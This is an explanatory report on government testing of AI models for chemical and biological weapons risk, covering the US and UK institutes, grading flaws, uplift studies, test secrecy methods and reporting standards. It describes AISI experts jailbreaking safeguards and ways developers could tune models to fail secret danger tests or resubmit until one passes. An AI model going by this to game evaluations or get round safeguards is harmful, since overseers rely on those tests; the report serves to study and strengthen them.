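### A small office close to the White House

The centre is poorly placed to make those decisions. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent head and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

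The centre's $10 million budget is small for the work it has to do. If the centre spent the full $3 million available under its agreement with Signature Science in one year, nearly a third of the budget would go to one contractor. The budget also has to cover cyber tests and work on foreign models and agents. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

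The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports on the safety of particular models. DualChem became public in October, but Scale, a private company that sells evaluations, announced the government-backed benchmark and published the scores.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said that President Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force and had asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

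Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that the administration is turning model safety into a matter of national security, which allows more secrecy and executive discretion. Toh also argues that such consequential decisions need a public explanation. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also being encouraged to set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

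The opposite view, which has some merit, is that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has little leverage because it relies on voluntary access, and companies may find it harder to refuse a request backed by the White House. TRAINS also needs several large departments to lend their weapons experts to a small office in the Commerce Department, and they would probably do so faster if the president's staff asked.

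The critics' worry is still the more serious one for chemical and biological tests. The Associated Press reports no case in which anyone changed a finding, but most of the evidence has to stay secret, so outsiders would struggle to notice if somebody did. A published pass mark would at least make it awkward to approve a model that had failed, but the centre doesn't have one. The White House has promised "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology, and it would be among the first to hear that an American company's new model was too dangerous to release.

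## The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the better-funded counterpart of the American testing centre, has published trends from its private chemistry and biology tests. Rishi Sunak, who created it in 2023 as prime minister, said companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile reprinted by News Times.

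In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, listed chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. A 2026 job advertisement from the institute describes a chemistry and biology team of machine learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists.

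### Open questions and specialists with doctorates

In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported that several models had performed about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private, expert-written questions covering basic and advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of biology. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, the human experts had web search and up to an hour. Later that year, in the joint tests with the US institute, experts still beat the models in most categories of a public question set, so whether a model had reached PhD level depended on the questions used.

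AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the fullest results and covers models released up to October of that year. By then AISI had two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. In the contaminated PCR example, a model would have to explain the stray band in writing instead of picking an explanation from a list, so the scores need little correction for guessing, as with the Virology Capabilities Test.

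AISI mostly reports how far models are above or below the experts. In biology, it puts models at −0.4 relative to the expert baseline in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025. These figures must be proportions of the experts' score, which was 38%, because a model 40 percentage points lower would have a negative score. The best models therefore went from about 23% to about 61%.

| Test | Experts' score | Best models in 2025 |
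|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | about 61% |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | "quickly catching up" |
| Biology troubleshooting | 44% | about 83% |
| Chemistry troubleshooting | 38% | – |
| Troubleshooting from images, three tasks | 42%, 48% and 64% | above the experts |

The troubleshooting questions are a subset of the two main sets and simulate common problems in experimental work. In AISI's tests, a model first beat the experts on them in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model tested did. The image tasks imitate how a novice would ask for help, pairing a photograph with a short question about, for example, a contaminated dish or an instrument reading. Models did not beat the experts on these until mid-2025.

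The headline figure that models are "up to 90% better" than experts at troubleshooting depends partly on how low the experts scored. A perfect model would be 127% better than experts where they score 44%, but only 56% better on the image task, where they score 64%. These relative percentages can't be compared between tests, and the plain scores would be more informative.

The experts also didn't all have PhDs. AISI counted some professionals as equivalent to PhD holders, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may not know how to diagnose a problem with a gel. AISI doesn't report how many of these professionals took the test or how they scored. But a few low scores are unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points in biology, let alone one of 39 points in troubleshooting.

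A bigger doubt is the reliability of the language models that mark the troubleshooting answers. A model being tested could list every plausible fault and pick up marks that a busy biologist would miss by writing down only the most likely one. AISI says that checking the quality of automated graders remains a significant focus. Its earlier work on laboratory protocols had shown that such graders can be badly wrong, and in July 2025 it published a statistical framework for assessing them.

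### Marking instructions for a petunia

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Writing one takes planning as well as knowledge, and there are usually several good ways to write it, so a simple answer key won't work. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains how AISI marks protocols. In the paper's example, a model must explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

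Experts write a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, and each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A language model grades each protocol by working up the rubric until it reaches a requirement that the protocol fails. A protocol that scores below 5 lacks something essential and wouldn't work as written. The model grades every protocol ten times, and AISI takes the median score.

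One early omission can therefore hold an otherwise excellent protocol at 2 out of 10. In a test for dangerous knowledge this could be misleading, because a user might find the missing item elsewhere. AISI therefore gives separate partial credits, worth one to four points, for each requirement that a protocol meets. It also runs the task with no outside information, with web search, and with relevant papers chosen by experts. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 30% better with the papers, but they made little difference to OpenAI's o1-preview.

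The automated grader judged 86% of o1-preview's petunia protocols feasible, and 61% of Claude's. AISI then gave human experts a small sample of the protocols it had judged feasible. The experts lowered the marks of more than 70% of them, mainly because the rubric required a protocol to name the particular vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) and the automated grader had often accepted a generic one.

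Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many of these protocols fell below 5. If all of them did, and the rate was the same for every model, o1-preview's 86% would fall to 26% or less. The true figure could be much higher, since a protocol marked down from 8 to 6 is still feasible. The experts also followed the rubric strictly, so their marks don't show whether leaving out the vector's name would have stopped anyone.

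Marking each protocol ten times reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with a systematic mistake like this one. If the grader wrongly accepts a generic vector 80% of the time, at least six of its ten marks will be wrong in about 97% of cases, so the median will be wrong more often than a single mark.

For the human check, AISI picks five protocols per task from those that the grader has passed. This is a good way to catch lenient marking, but it misses workable protocols that the grader has failed, perhaps because they use a valid method missing from the rubric. Failing a workable protocol is the worse mistake in a danger test because it understates what the model can do. Adding a few failed protocols to the sample would take little extra work.

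By the time of the Trends Report, AISI was using two grading models and had tried some of the protocols in a wet lab to check the rubric scores. The Trends Report dates the first feasible protocols for AISI's dual-use biology tasks to late 2024. It also says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing these protocols, but it doesn't give the experts' score for this, although it does for the question sets.

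Models were weaker at designing a whole plasmid on their own. A plasmid is a small circle of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With search and bioinformatics tools, models could find the DNA sequences for one, but they struggled to complete the design and made errors such as joining the sequences in the wrong order.

### What 4.7 times the odds means

In AISI's best-known result, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol when they had a frontier model and the internet rather than the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS contrasted this with a wet-lab trial that found no significant effect.

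It is easy to read this as "almost five times as likely", but odds are not probabilities. If *p* is the chance of success,

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If 10% of the internet group succeeded, their odds were 1 to 9, and multiplying by 4.7 gives a success rate of 34% with a model, 3.4 times as high. If half the internet group succeeded, the rate with a model would be 82%, only 1.6 times as high. If 2% did, it would be about 9%, and "almost five times" would be roughly right. A government would worry far more about 82% than about 9%, but AISI doesn't give either group's success rate, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest.

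The interval does give a rough idea of the study's size, which AISI doesn't state either. If it is a 95% interval from a simple comparison of two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is

ln(7.9 / 2.8) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.26.

An error that small requires at least 130 independent protocols in each group. There may have been fewer participants than protocols, because each person may have written several. Still, the study was probably not tiny, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

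The laboratory work that AISI describes was a check on selected AI-generated protocols. AISI doesn't say that any novices carried out the protocols they had written. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI had tested the capability in a real wet lab, which may overstate how much of the result was physically tested.

### Novices at the bench

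AISI has also put novices in a laboratory. Pencharz and colleagues, who call uplift studies the gold standard, wrote in December 2024 that AISI had run several. AISI developed the protocol tasks as a cheaper substitute.

AISI has published only two findings from the laboratory work in the Trends Report. Novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. AISI doesn't name the tasks or give the number of participants or the success rate for people without a model. It says it hopes to publish more.

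Without a comparison, the first finding provides very little evidence about uplift. The second is hard to interpret because patient, determined people probably ask more questions and would probably do better at the bench anyway. To separate the effect of using the model from the effect of those traits, AISI would have to randomly assign participants to heavy or light use.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, goes further than these findings allow. It says AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach", which means the same people could not have done the work without a model. AISI may have the data to support this claim, but it hasn't published them.

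AISI could report that, say, 14 of 40 people completed "task A" without revealing anything about the task, so the need to keep hazardous methods secret doesn't explain the missing numbers. It has allowed that much detail elsewhere. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gives the dates, design and number of participants (157) for a trial that AISI commissioned.

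### What an outsider can check

AISI withholds the questions, the details of its high-risk tasks and the names of the models. It has strong reasons to withhold the questions, the same ones that apply to the Virology Capabilities Test. The models' names, however, wouldn't help an attacker write a protocol. AISI says it wants to illustrate trends rather than compare particular models or developers. Anonymity may also make companies more willing to grant access before release, which they are free to refuse. But readers can't tell from the Trends Report whether a model they use is one of those that beat the experts.

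AISI also doesn't publish a pass mark. It assesses models against the companies' own risk thresholds but doesn't report the results. When a company says its new model is below its danger threshold, the public therefore doesn't know whether that is right, though AISI may well know.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how companies' model reports should describe chemical and biological evaluations. Readers should be able to see what an evaluation tests, how it was carried out and how the results inform decisions. AISI is not a developer, but it can fairly be judged by the same standard. It does reasonably well on the first two points, at least for its question sets, where it gives the subjects, the number of questions, the expert scores and the number of repeats, but it does badly at showing how the results inform decisions.

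Outsiders can check the method more easily than the results. Anyone working with a few plant biologists could write a rubric for the petunia task, run the task on today's models and measure how often the automated grader disagrees with the experts. SecureBio also found that models outperformed virologists, using different questions and much stricter marking, which gives the main finding some independent support.

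The published scores are more likely to underestimate than overestimate what a determined user could get from a model. AISI often can't retrain a model for the task, doesn't give models the maximum computing time and doesn't always build special tools around them. Lenient grading, however, would inflate the scores.

### Advice without a veto

AISI tests models before and after release, but it can't block a release, which is the company's decision. According to *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet on the Trends Report, AISI's findings help companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions" and strengthen their safeguards.

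Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, is an example, although the danger there was cyber attacks. News Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely, but Anthropic had already decided on its own judgement to withhold the model from the public.

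AISI has probably influenced safeguards more than release, but this is hard to document. The factsheet names no company that changed its safeguards because of an AISI finding. The closest example is a pair of tests in the Trends Report, in which an AISI expert acted as an attacker and tried to get two systems to answer requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes to find an attack that worked across many such requests on the first system. The second system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as much effort.

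This is real progress, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But the two systems are anonymous and may come from different companies, so the comparison can't show that any company fixed the weaknesses AISI had found. AISI credits several changes by companies, including new training methods, extra monitoring and more effort to find and repair weaknesses. Its own testing contributes to that effort. AISI has found a working attack on every system it has tested.

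AISI found only a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation between models (R² = 0.097). The effort a company had put into its defences seemed to matter far more. Governments therefore have good reason to keep testing safeguards separately, even once they know that a model has surpassed the experts.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab and its sponsors

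On 24 October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million of spending, mostly for defence against AI-related threats to health and security. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* lists an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more to the Lab.

The Lab's role will differ from AISI's. Its first jobs are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's text, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Hindustan Times reports a further aim, to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government also wants the Lab to improve resilience to risks that AI creates, but its text doesn't mention testing language models or advising on their release.

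Unlike the public share, the companies' share also comes as services rather than money. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) explains that the Lab can spend the credits on using the two companies' models. These contributions make up two-thirds of the £300 million headline figure. They are valued at what a customer would pay, which isn't necessarily what they cost the companies, and the Lab can't use them to hire a virologist or buy a rival's product.

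There are still decent reasons to accept it. Britain has no frontier model of its own and could hardly build one on this budget, since Anthropic alone had operating expenses of more than $12 billion last year, about 90 times the public money for the Lab. A laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens also needs more than an ordinary subscription, because the safeguards on public models would block many of its questions. Both companies are offering trusted access, which is limited to users they have vetted. The public benefits if the strongest models are used in vaccine research, whoever pays for them.

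The problem is that the government is becoming a partner of the companies whose models AISI tests. This began before the Lab. On the day ministers renamed AISI in 2025, they also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. Matt Clifford, who praised the Lab on Anthropic's behalf in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Reid, 2026), used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. AISI also recruits from the industry. The Star (2026), which ran the same New York Times profile as News Times, describes it as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google.

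None of this is evidence that anyone has softened a result. Governments need people who understand the models, and most of those people have worked for the companies that make them. The credits also do not fund AISI's tests. But AISI depends on the companies for access and, as with the American centre, outsiders would struggle to notice if it treated one of them leniently.

The government says that the Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, whose details it has yet to announce. The terms of the companies' support will matter at least as much, and should let the Lab publish an unfavourable finding about a sponsor's model without losing its access. Ministers could publish those terms before the Lab uses any credits.

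## Keeping the questions and answers secret

AISI, SecureBio and Scale AI all withhold their test questions, for three possible reasons. An attacker may learn something from the questions, the questions may leak into a model's training data, or a developer may tune a model to a known pass mark. Each problem needs a different precaution.

### Why keep a test secret

Even without answers, the questions can point an attacker in a useful direction. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023), a proposal for publishing sensitive tests more safely, cites extremists who took up biological weapons only after their enemies repeatedly said how easy such weapons were to make. The precaution against this is to show the questions to as few people as possible, perhaps permanently.

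An attacker would learn nothing from the PCR question about the stray band, but the question could still leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had their final training as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one new question, then continued the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 34.6% of the questions in GPQA-Main, a public set of graduate-level science questions, complete with options and correct answers that were not in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of the set.

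Counting every leaked question as wrong cut ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without the leak.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much a leak changes a score, using invented four-option programming tasks whose answers no model could work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, so rewording a leaked question doesn't make it safe to reuse. But even the largest gain means that the model learned only about 14% of the answers, after correction for guessing, although each answer appeared 64 times in training. A single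 copy on the internet may raise scores much less.

A developer can also tune a model to a test by training it on similar questions instead of the test's own. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran a comparison between familiar coding tasks and slightly altered versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the familiar tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. In a weapons test the developer wants a low score, so tuning would show up as a higher score on the altered questions.

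Even if the questions and answers stay secret, a developer can keep submitting versions of a model until one passes. Suppose a model must score below 50% to pass, and every version would average 52% over a very large number of questions. On a set of 322 questions, about one version in four would score below 50% by chance. A developer who could submit five versions, each tested on a fresh set, would have about a 74% chance that at least one passes. The evaluator therefore has to limit the number of attempts and record all of them.

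### From marker strings to classified rooms

The table lists the main methods, roughly from the simplest to the strongest.

| Method | Who sees the questions | Who sees the answers | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string in a public file | Everyone | Everyone | The developer |
| Held-out questions | The authors, and the developer if the test runs on its servers | The authors | Usually the developer |
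| Rotating set | The authors, then everyone once a set retires | The authors, then everyone | Usually the developer |
| Access by agreement | The evaluator, and possibly the developer | The evaluator | The developer |
| Government machines | Officials | Officials | Officials, who have a copy |
| Classified testing | People with clearance | People with clearance | Depends on the agreement, but the test runs in a secure environment |

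A marker string, or canary string, is a unique run of characters that authors put in their test files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on LessWrong, traces the idea to BIG-bench, a large public benchmark from 2022. Several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have since reproduced BIG-bench's marker. This shows that their training data included text containing the marker, but that text may have been a blog post about the benchmark rather than the questions.

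Google looks for the text of the test questions instead of the marker. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this is stronger because it also catches copies that have lost their marker. That seems right for public tests. But if a test is secret, the developer would have to be given the questions to search for them, while it can search for a marker without seeing any questions.

Markers can also help detect a leak. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses the same marker in its public files and on every item of an unpublished set. If a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the public files, the private set has probably leaked. But a developer that trains on much of the internet would struggle to be sure it never collected a public file. Giving the private set its own marker would avoid this problem.

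Held-out questions, which are never published, offer more protection, but an evaluator who sends one to a model on a company's servers also sends it to the company. Whether the company stores the question, reads it or trains on it depends on what the company has promised and how well it keeps those promises. The evaluator keeps the answer key, though a company with enough biologists could write its own.

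A rotating set limits the damage by replacing questions regularly, as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do for general and coding skills. Writing 300 new questions every three months would cost about $60,000 a year at WMDP's rate of about $50 a question. Harder questions would cost more, and each new set would need its own expert baseline. Getting just one expert answer to each of 300 questions would take 75 to 150 hours at the Virology Capabilities Test's pace of 15 to 30 minutes a question. The sets will also differ in difficulty, so evaluators should carry some questions over from one set to the next to keep scores comparable. If the questions are hazardous, nobody can publish them even after they are replaced.

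Access by agreement usually means that an outside group tests a model before release and keeps control of its questions. SecureBio had about a week to run its tests on the two early versions of GPT-5.5, and three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand. SecureBio could see the answers but not the weights. This arrangement gives less protection against tuning a model to the test when the company helps write the test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a set of long virology tasks that Anthropic developed with SecureBio, so Anthropic presumably knows what the tasks are.

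Governments can avoid sending questions to a company by running its model themselves. According to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the American testing centre, CAISI, downloaded the public weights of this Chinese model and ran them on its own cloud servers, but it used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online services. It therefore sent its sensitive biology questions to the American companies' services, but not to Z.ai, the Chinese developer.

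Running another developer's model also takes care. The centre found that mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and it reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. A government computer isn't automatically secure. On 1 October 2026, UK AISI published an update on recent security changes to its own tests "and the work that remains".

### Publishing questions with hashed answers

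Bricman's proposal is for people who want an open test but can't publish the answers. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Many websites store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, then hash whatever a user types and compare the two.

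A hashmark, as Bricman calls such a test, takes four steps to make:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers, mixing in the text of the question so that the same answer to two questions gives two different hashes. The experts send the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without any answers. The experts answer those they are confident about and return only the hashes.
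3. The auditor drops every question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

Anyone can then put a question to a model, hash its answer and see whether it matches. The auditor never learns the answers.

Because the hashes have to match exactly, each question needs one unambiguous answer, in a format the experts agree on beforehand. If a question asks for the temperature at which the dairy ripens its secret blue cheese, "9.5 °C" and "9.5 degrees" give different hashes, so two experts who gave the same temperature would seem to disagree.

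The method's main weakness is that an attacker can guess. With *N* possible answers, *t* minutes to compute a hash and *c* processor cores, trying everything takes at most

time = *N* × *t* / *c*.

An attacker can find the answer to a four-option question in at most four tries, however good the hash is. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hash. With suitable settings, the argon2id function takes about a minute per hash on one core of an ordinary computer. An honest evaluator with 300 questions can easily wait the five hours this takes, but an attacker has to spend a minute on every guess.

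| Type of answer | Possible answers | Longest search on one core |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes |
| Ripening temperature, 0–30 °C in half degrees | 61 | about 1 hour |
| Any selection from ten statements | 1,023 | about 17 hours |
| One name from a list of 100 million | 100,000,000 | about 190 years |

Multiple-choice tests such as WMDP are therefore unsuitable, and so are tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, where even the answers to the longest questions could be found in less than a day. Even for the last row, 1,000 cores could try every candidate in ten weeks. A language model could also shorten the search by ranking the candidates. If the right answer were among its first 1,000 guesses, one core would find it within 17 hours. Bricman admits that slow hashing and mixing in the question are the only defences against this, but argues that a model that can narrow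 the search this much already has part of the knowledge.

Bricman also considers adding unimportant questions as decoys. If only a tenth of the questions mattered, an attacker would waste most of their effort. But a model that could answer all the dangerous questions and nothing else would then score only 10%, which an official would find reassuring.

Hashing does little to address the other reasons for secrecy. The questions are public, so they can still draw attention to a dangerous subject, and a developer can train a model to fail them. A company can also test its model privately and lie about the result. Bricman says that hashmarks are useful only to people who want the truth about a model they can already run. They are therefore a decent tool for a university group or a conscientious developer, but a poor basis for deciding whether a model should be released.

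### Secure enclaves

When a government wants to test a closed model, it doesn't want to give the company its questions, and the company doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read, could let them run the test without either side seeing the other's secret. The hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, so each side can check that the enclave is running only the program they agreed on.

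OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The institute and Anthropic each posted a mock version of their secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used these to write the test program, which both organisations reviewed and approved. The real model and questions were then encrypted and sent to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave used an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. Only the researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down.

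GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent most of the rest writing the test and agreeing to it. A real evaluation, with dozens of tests and several lawyers involved, would presumably take much longer.

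The pilot showed that two organisations can agree on such a test and run it, but not that the method works for a frontier model, which needs many chips at once. Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could reveal details of the model. They also left visible the model's architecture, which a company would want to hide. Both sides still had to trust NVIDIA and Microsoft to verify the hardware's signature.

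An enclave also can't prove that the company has loaded the model it intends to release. The company could publish a hash of the weights before the test, and an inspector could later compare it with a hash of the released model. That would catch a substitution only if the inspector had the right to inspect the company's servers.

In principle, this method suits a release test better than the others. A developer who never sees the questions can't train on them, and doesn't have to trust the government with weights worth billions of dollars. So far, though, the evidence covers only five rows of data and GPT-2.

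### What the nuclear agency shared

The closest precedent for testing with classified knowledge comes from nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the early work as an effort to use Claude safely in top secret environments, while Anthropic describes it as an assessment of whether its models could help spread nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what the models would reveal.

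NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept its classified knowledge secret and wrote the list so that people without access to that knowledge could use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and did not share its users' conversations with NNSA. It tested the classifier on prompts it had made up, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked that the prompts' labels were right.

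The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the mistakes were therefore missed threats, and the proportion of worrying prompts in the test must have been

(1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%.

If there were about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless, too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Among 100,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects, ten of them dangerous, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. After Anthropic started using the real classifier, it flagged some harmless conversations, such as ones about news from the Middle East. A further step that reviews several flagged conversations together classified these as harmless.

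The arrangement is a good model for biology and chemistry in that a government can turn secret knowledge into rules that a company can use without learning the secrets, and then check whether the company has applied them properly. But the published figures describe only a safeguard, not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons or what result would have worried NNSA. Dividing up the relevant knowledge would also be harder in biology, because much of it is in open journals and no single agency controls the rest.

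### What outsiders lose

Outsiders can't find bad questions in a private test such as DualChem or effectively challenge its verdict. The American centre describes its private biology safeguard test in two sentences, explaining that the test contains sensitive questions and measures whether models answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct. The centre doesn't say how many questions the test has, and it has since stopped publishing its research.

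Companies' private tests can be just as opaque. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used 33 private questions on biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers can't tell whether these questions test knowledge of simple facts or planning. With so few questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and one mistake in the answer key changes the result by three points.

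STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, aims to let outsiders judge such tests without seeing all the questions. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and the main ones are:

| Group | What a company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger and ability in question, the scores that would suggest or rule out that ability, and a sample question |
| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading works, and how well graders agree |
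| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the prompts and tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were, how they worked, and what they scored |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, any disagreements, and the time for review before release |

For each criterion, a model report gets one point, half a point or nothing. A company may black out the dangerous parts of a sample question as long as readers can still see how complex it is. It may also leave out other sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in the model report.

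Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. A report that combined the best example of each practice from all three would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

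The omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier format with one correct answer per question. It reported that both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. When SecureBio later used the test's usual, harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the missing expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level with them on the others, although the experts had taken the virology test in the harder format.

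These three reports came out in the spring of 2025, before STREAM, and may not represent current practice. Reed and colleagues also had to make some subjective judgements, though they invited the companies to object.

STREAM covers how well a company describes a test. McCaslin and colleagues state that it doesn't measure whether the test is good or the model is safe. It would have exposed the missing baseline and made the easier format harder to overlook, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer in a secret answer key. Somebody outside the project has to see the questions to catch that kind of error. An independent panel could recheck a random sample and publish the error rate without publishing any of the questions. This would cost little and give outsiders at least one number to use in judging the verdict.

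None of the three reports included a sample question, full details of elicitation or specific results that would have changed its conclusion. Sample questions and elicitation methods can be sensitive, which partly excuses the first two omissions, but the third is much harder to excuse. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine several results into a verdict. A company that keeps its questions secret can still announce its pass mark in advance, because an attacker learns nothing from it and it is hard to tune a model to it without the questions.

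## Whether test scores predict real help to novices

Anyone who sets a danger threshold on a benchmark assumes that people can do more with a model that scores well. The benchmark can't test this assumption because it measures the model's answers without a human user. A novice would still have to get the right answer from the model and then apply it with real materials.

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help novices, one with computer-based tasks and one in a physical laboratory. Models helped a great deal with the computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, novices with models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet.

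Earlier studies had looked only at written plans. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in quality, but the participants used public models and struggled with refusals. The same year, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Current models are far stronger, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

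### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and several of its successors. Ten came from non-scientific fields such as English and film. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each usually did one long coding task, either with or without models.

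Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those given language models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. The study's software recorded every use of the models it provided but could not detect chatbot use elsewhere.

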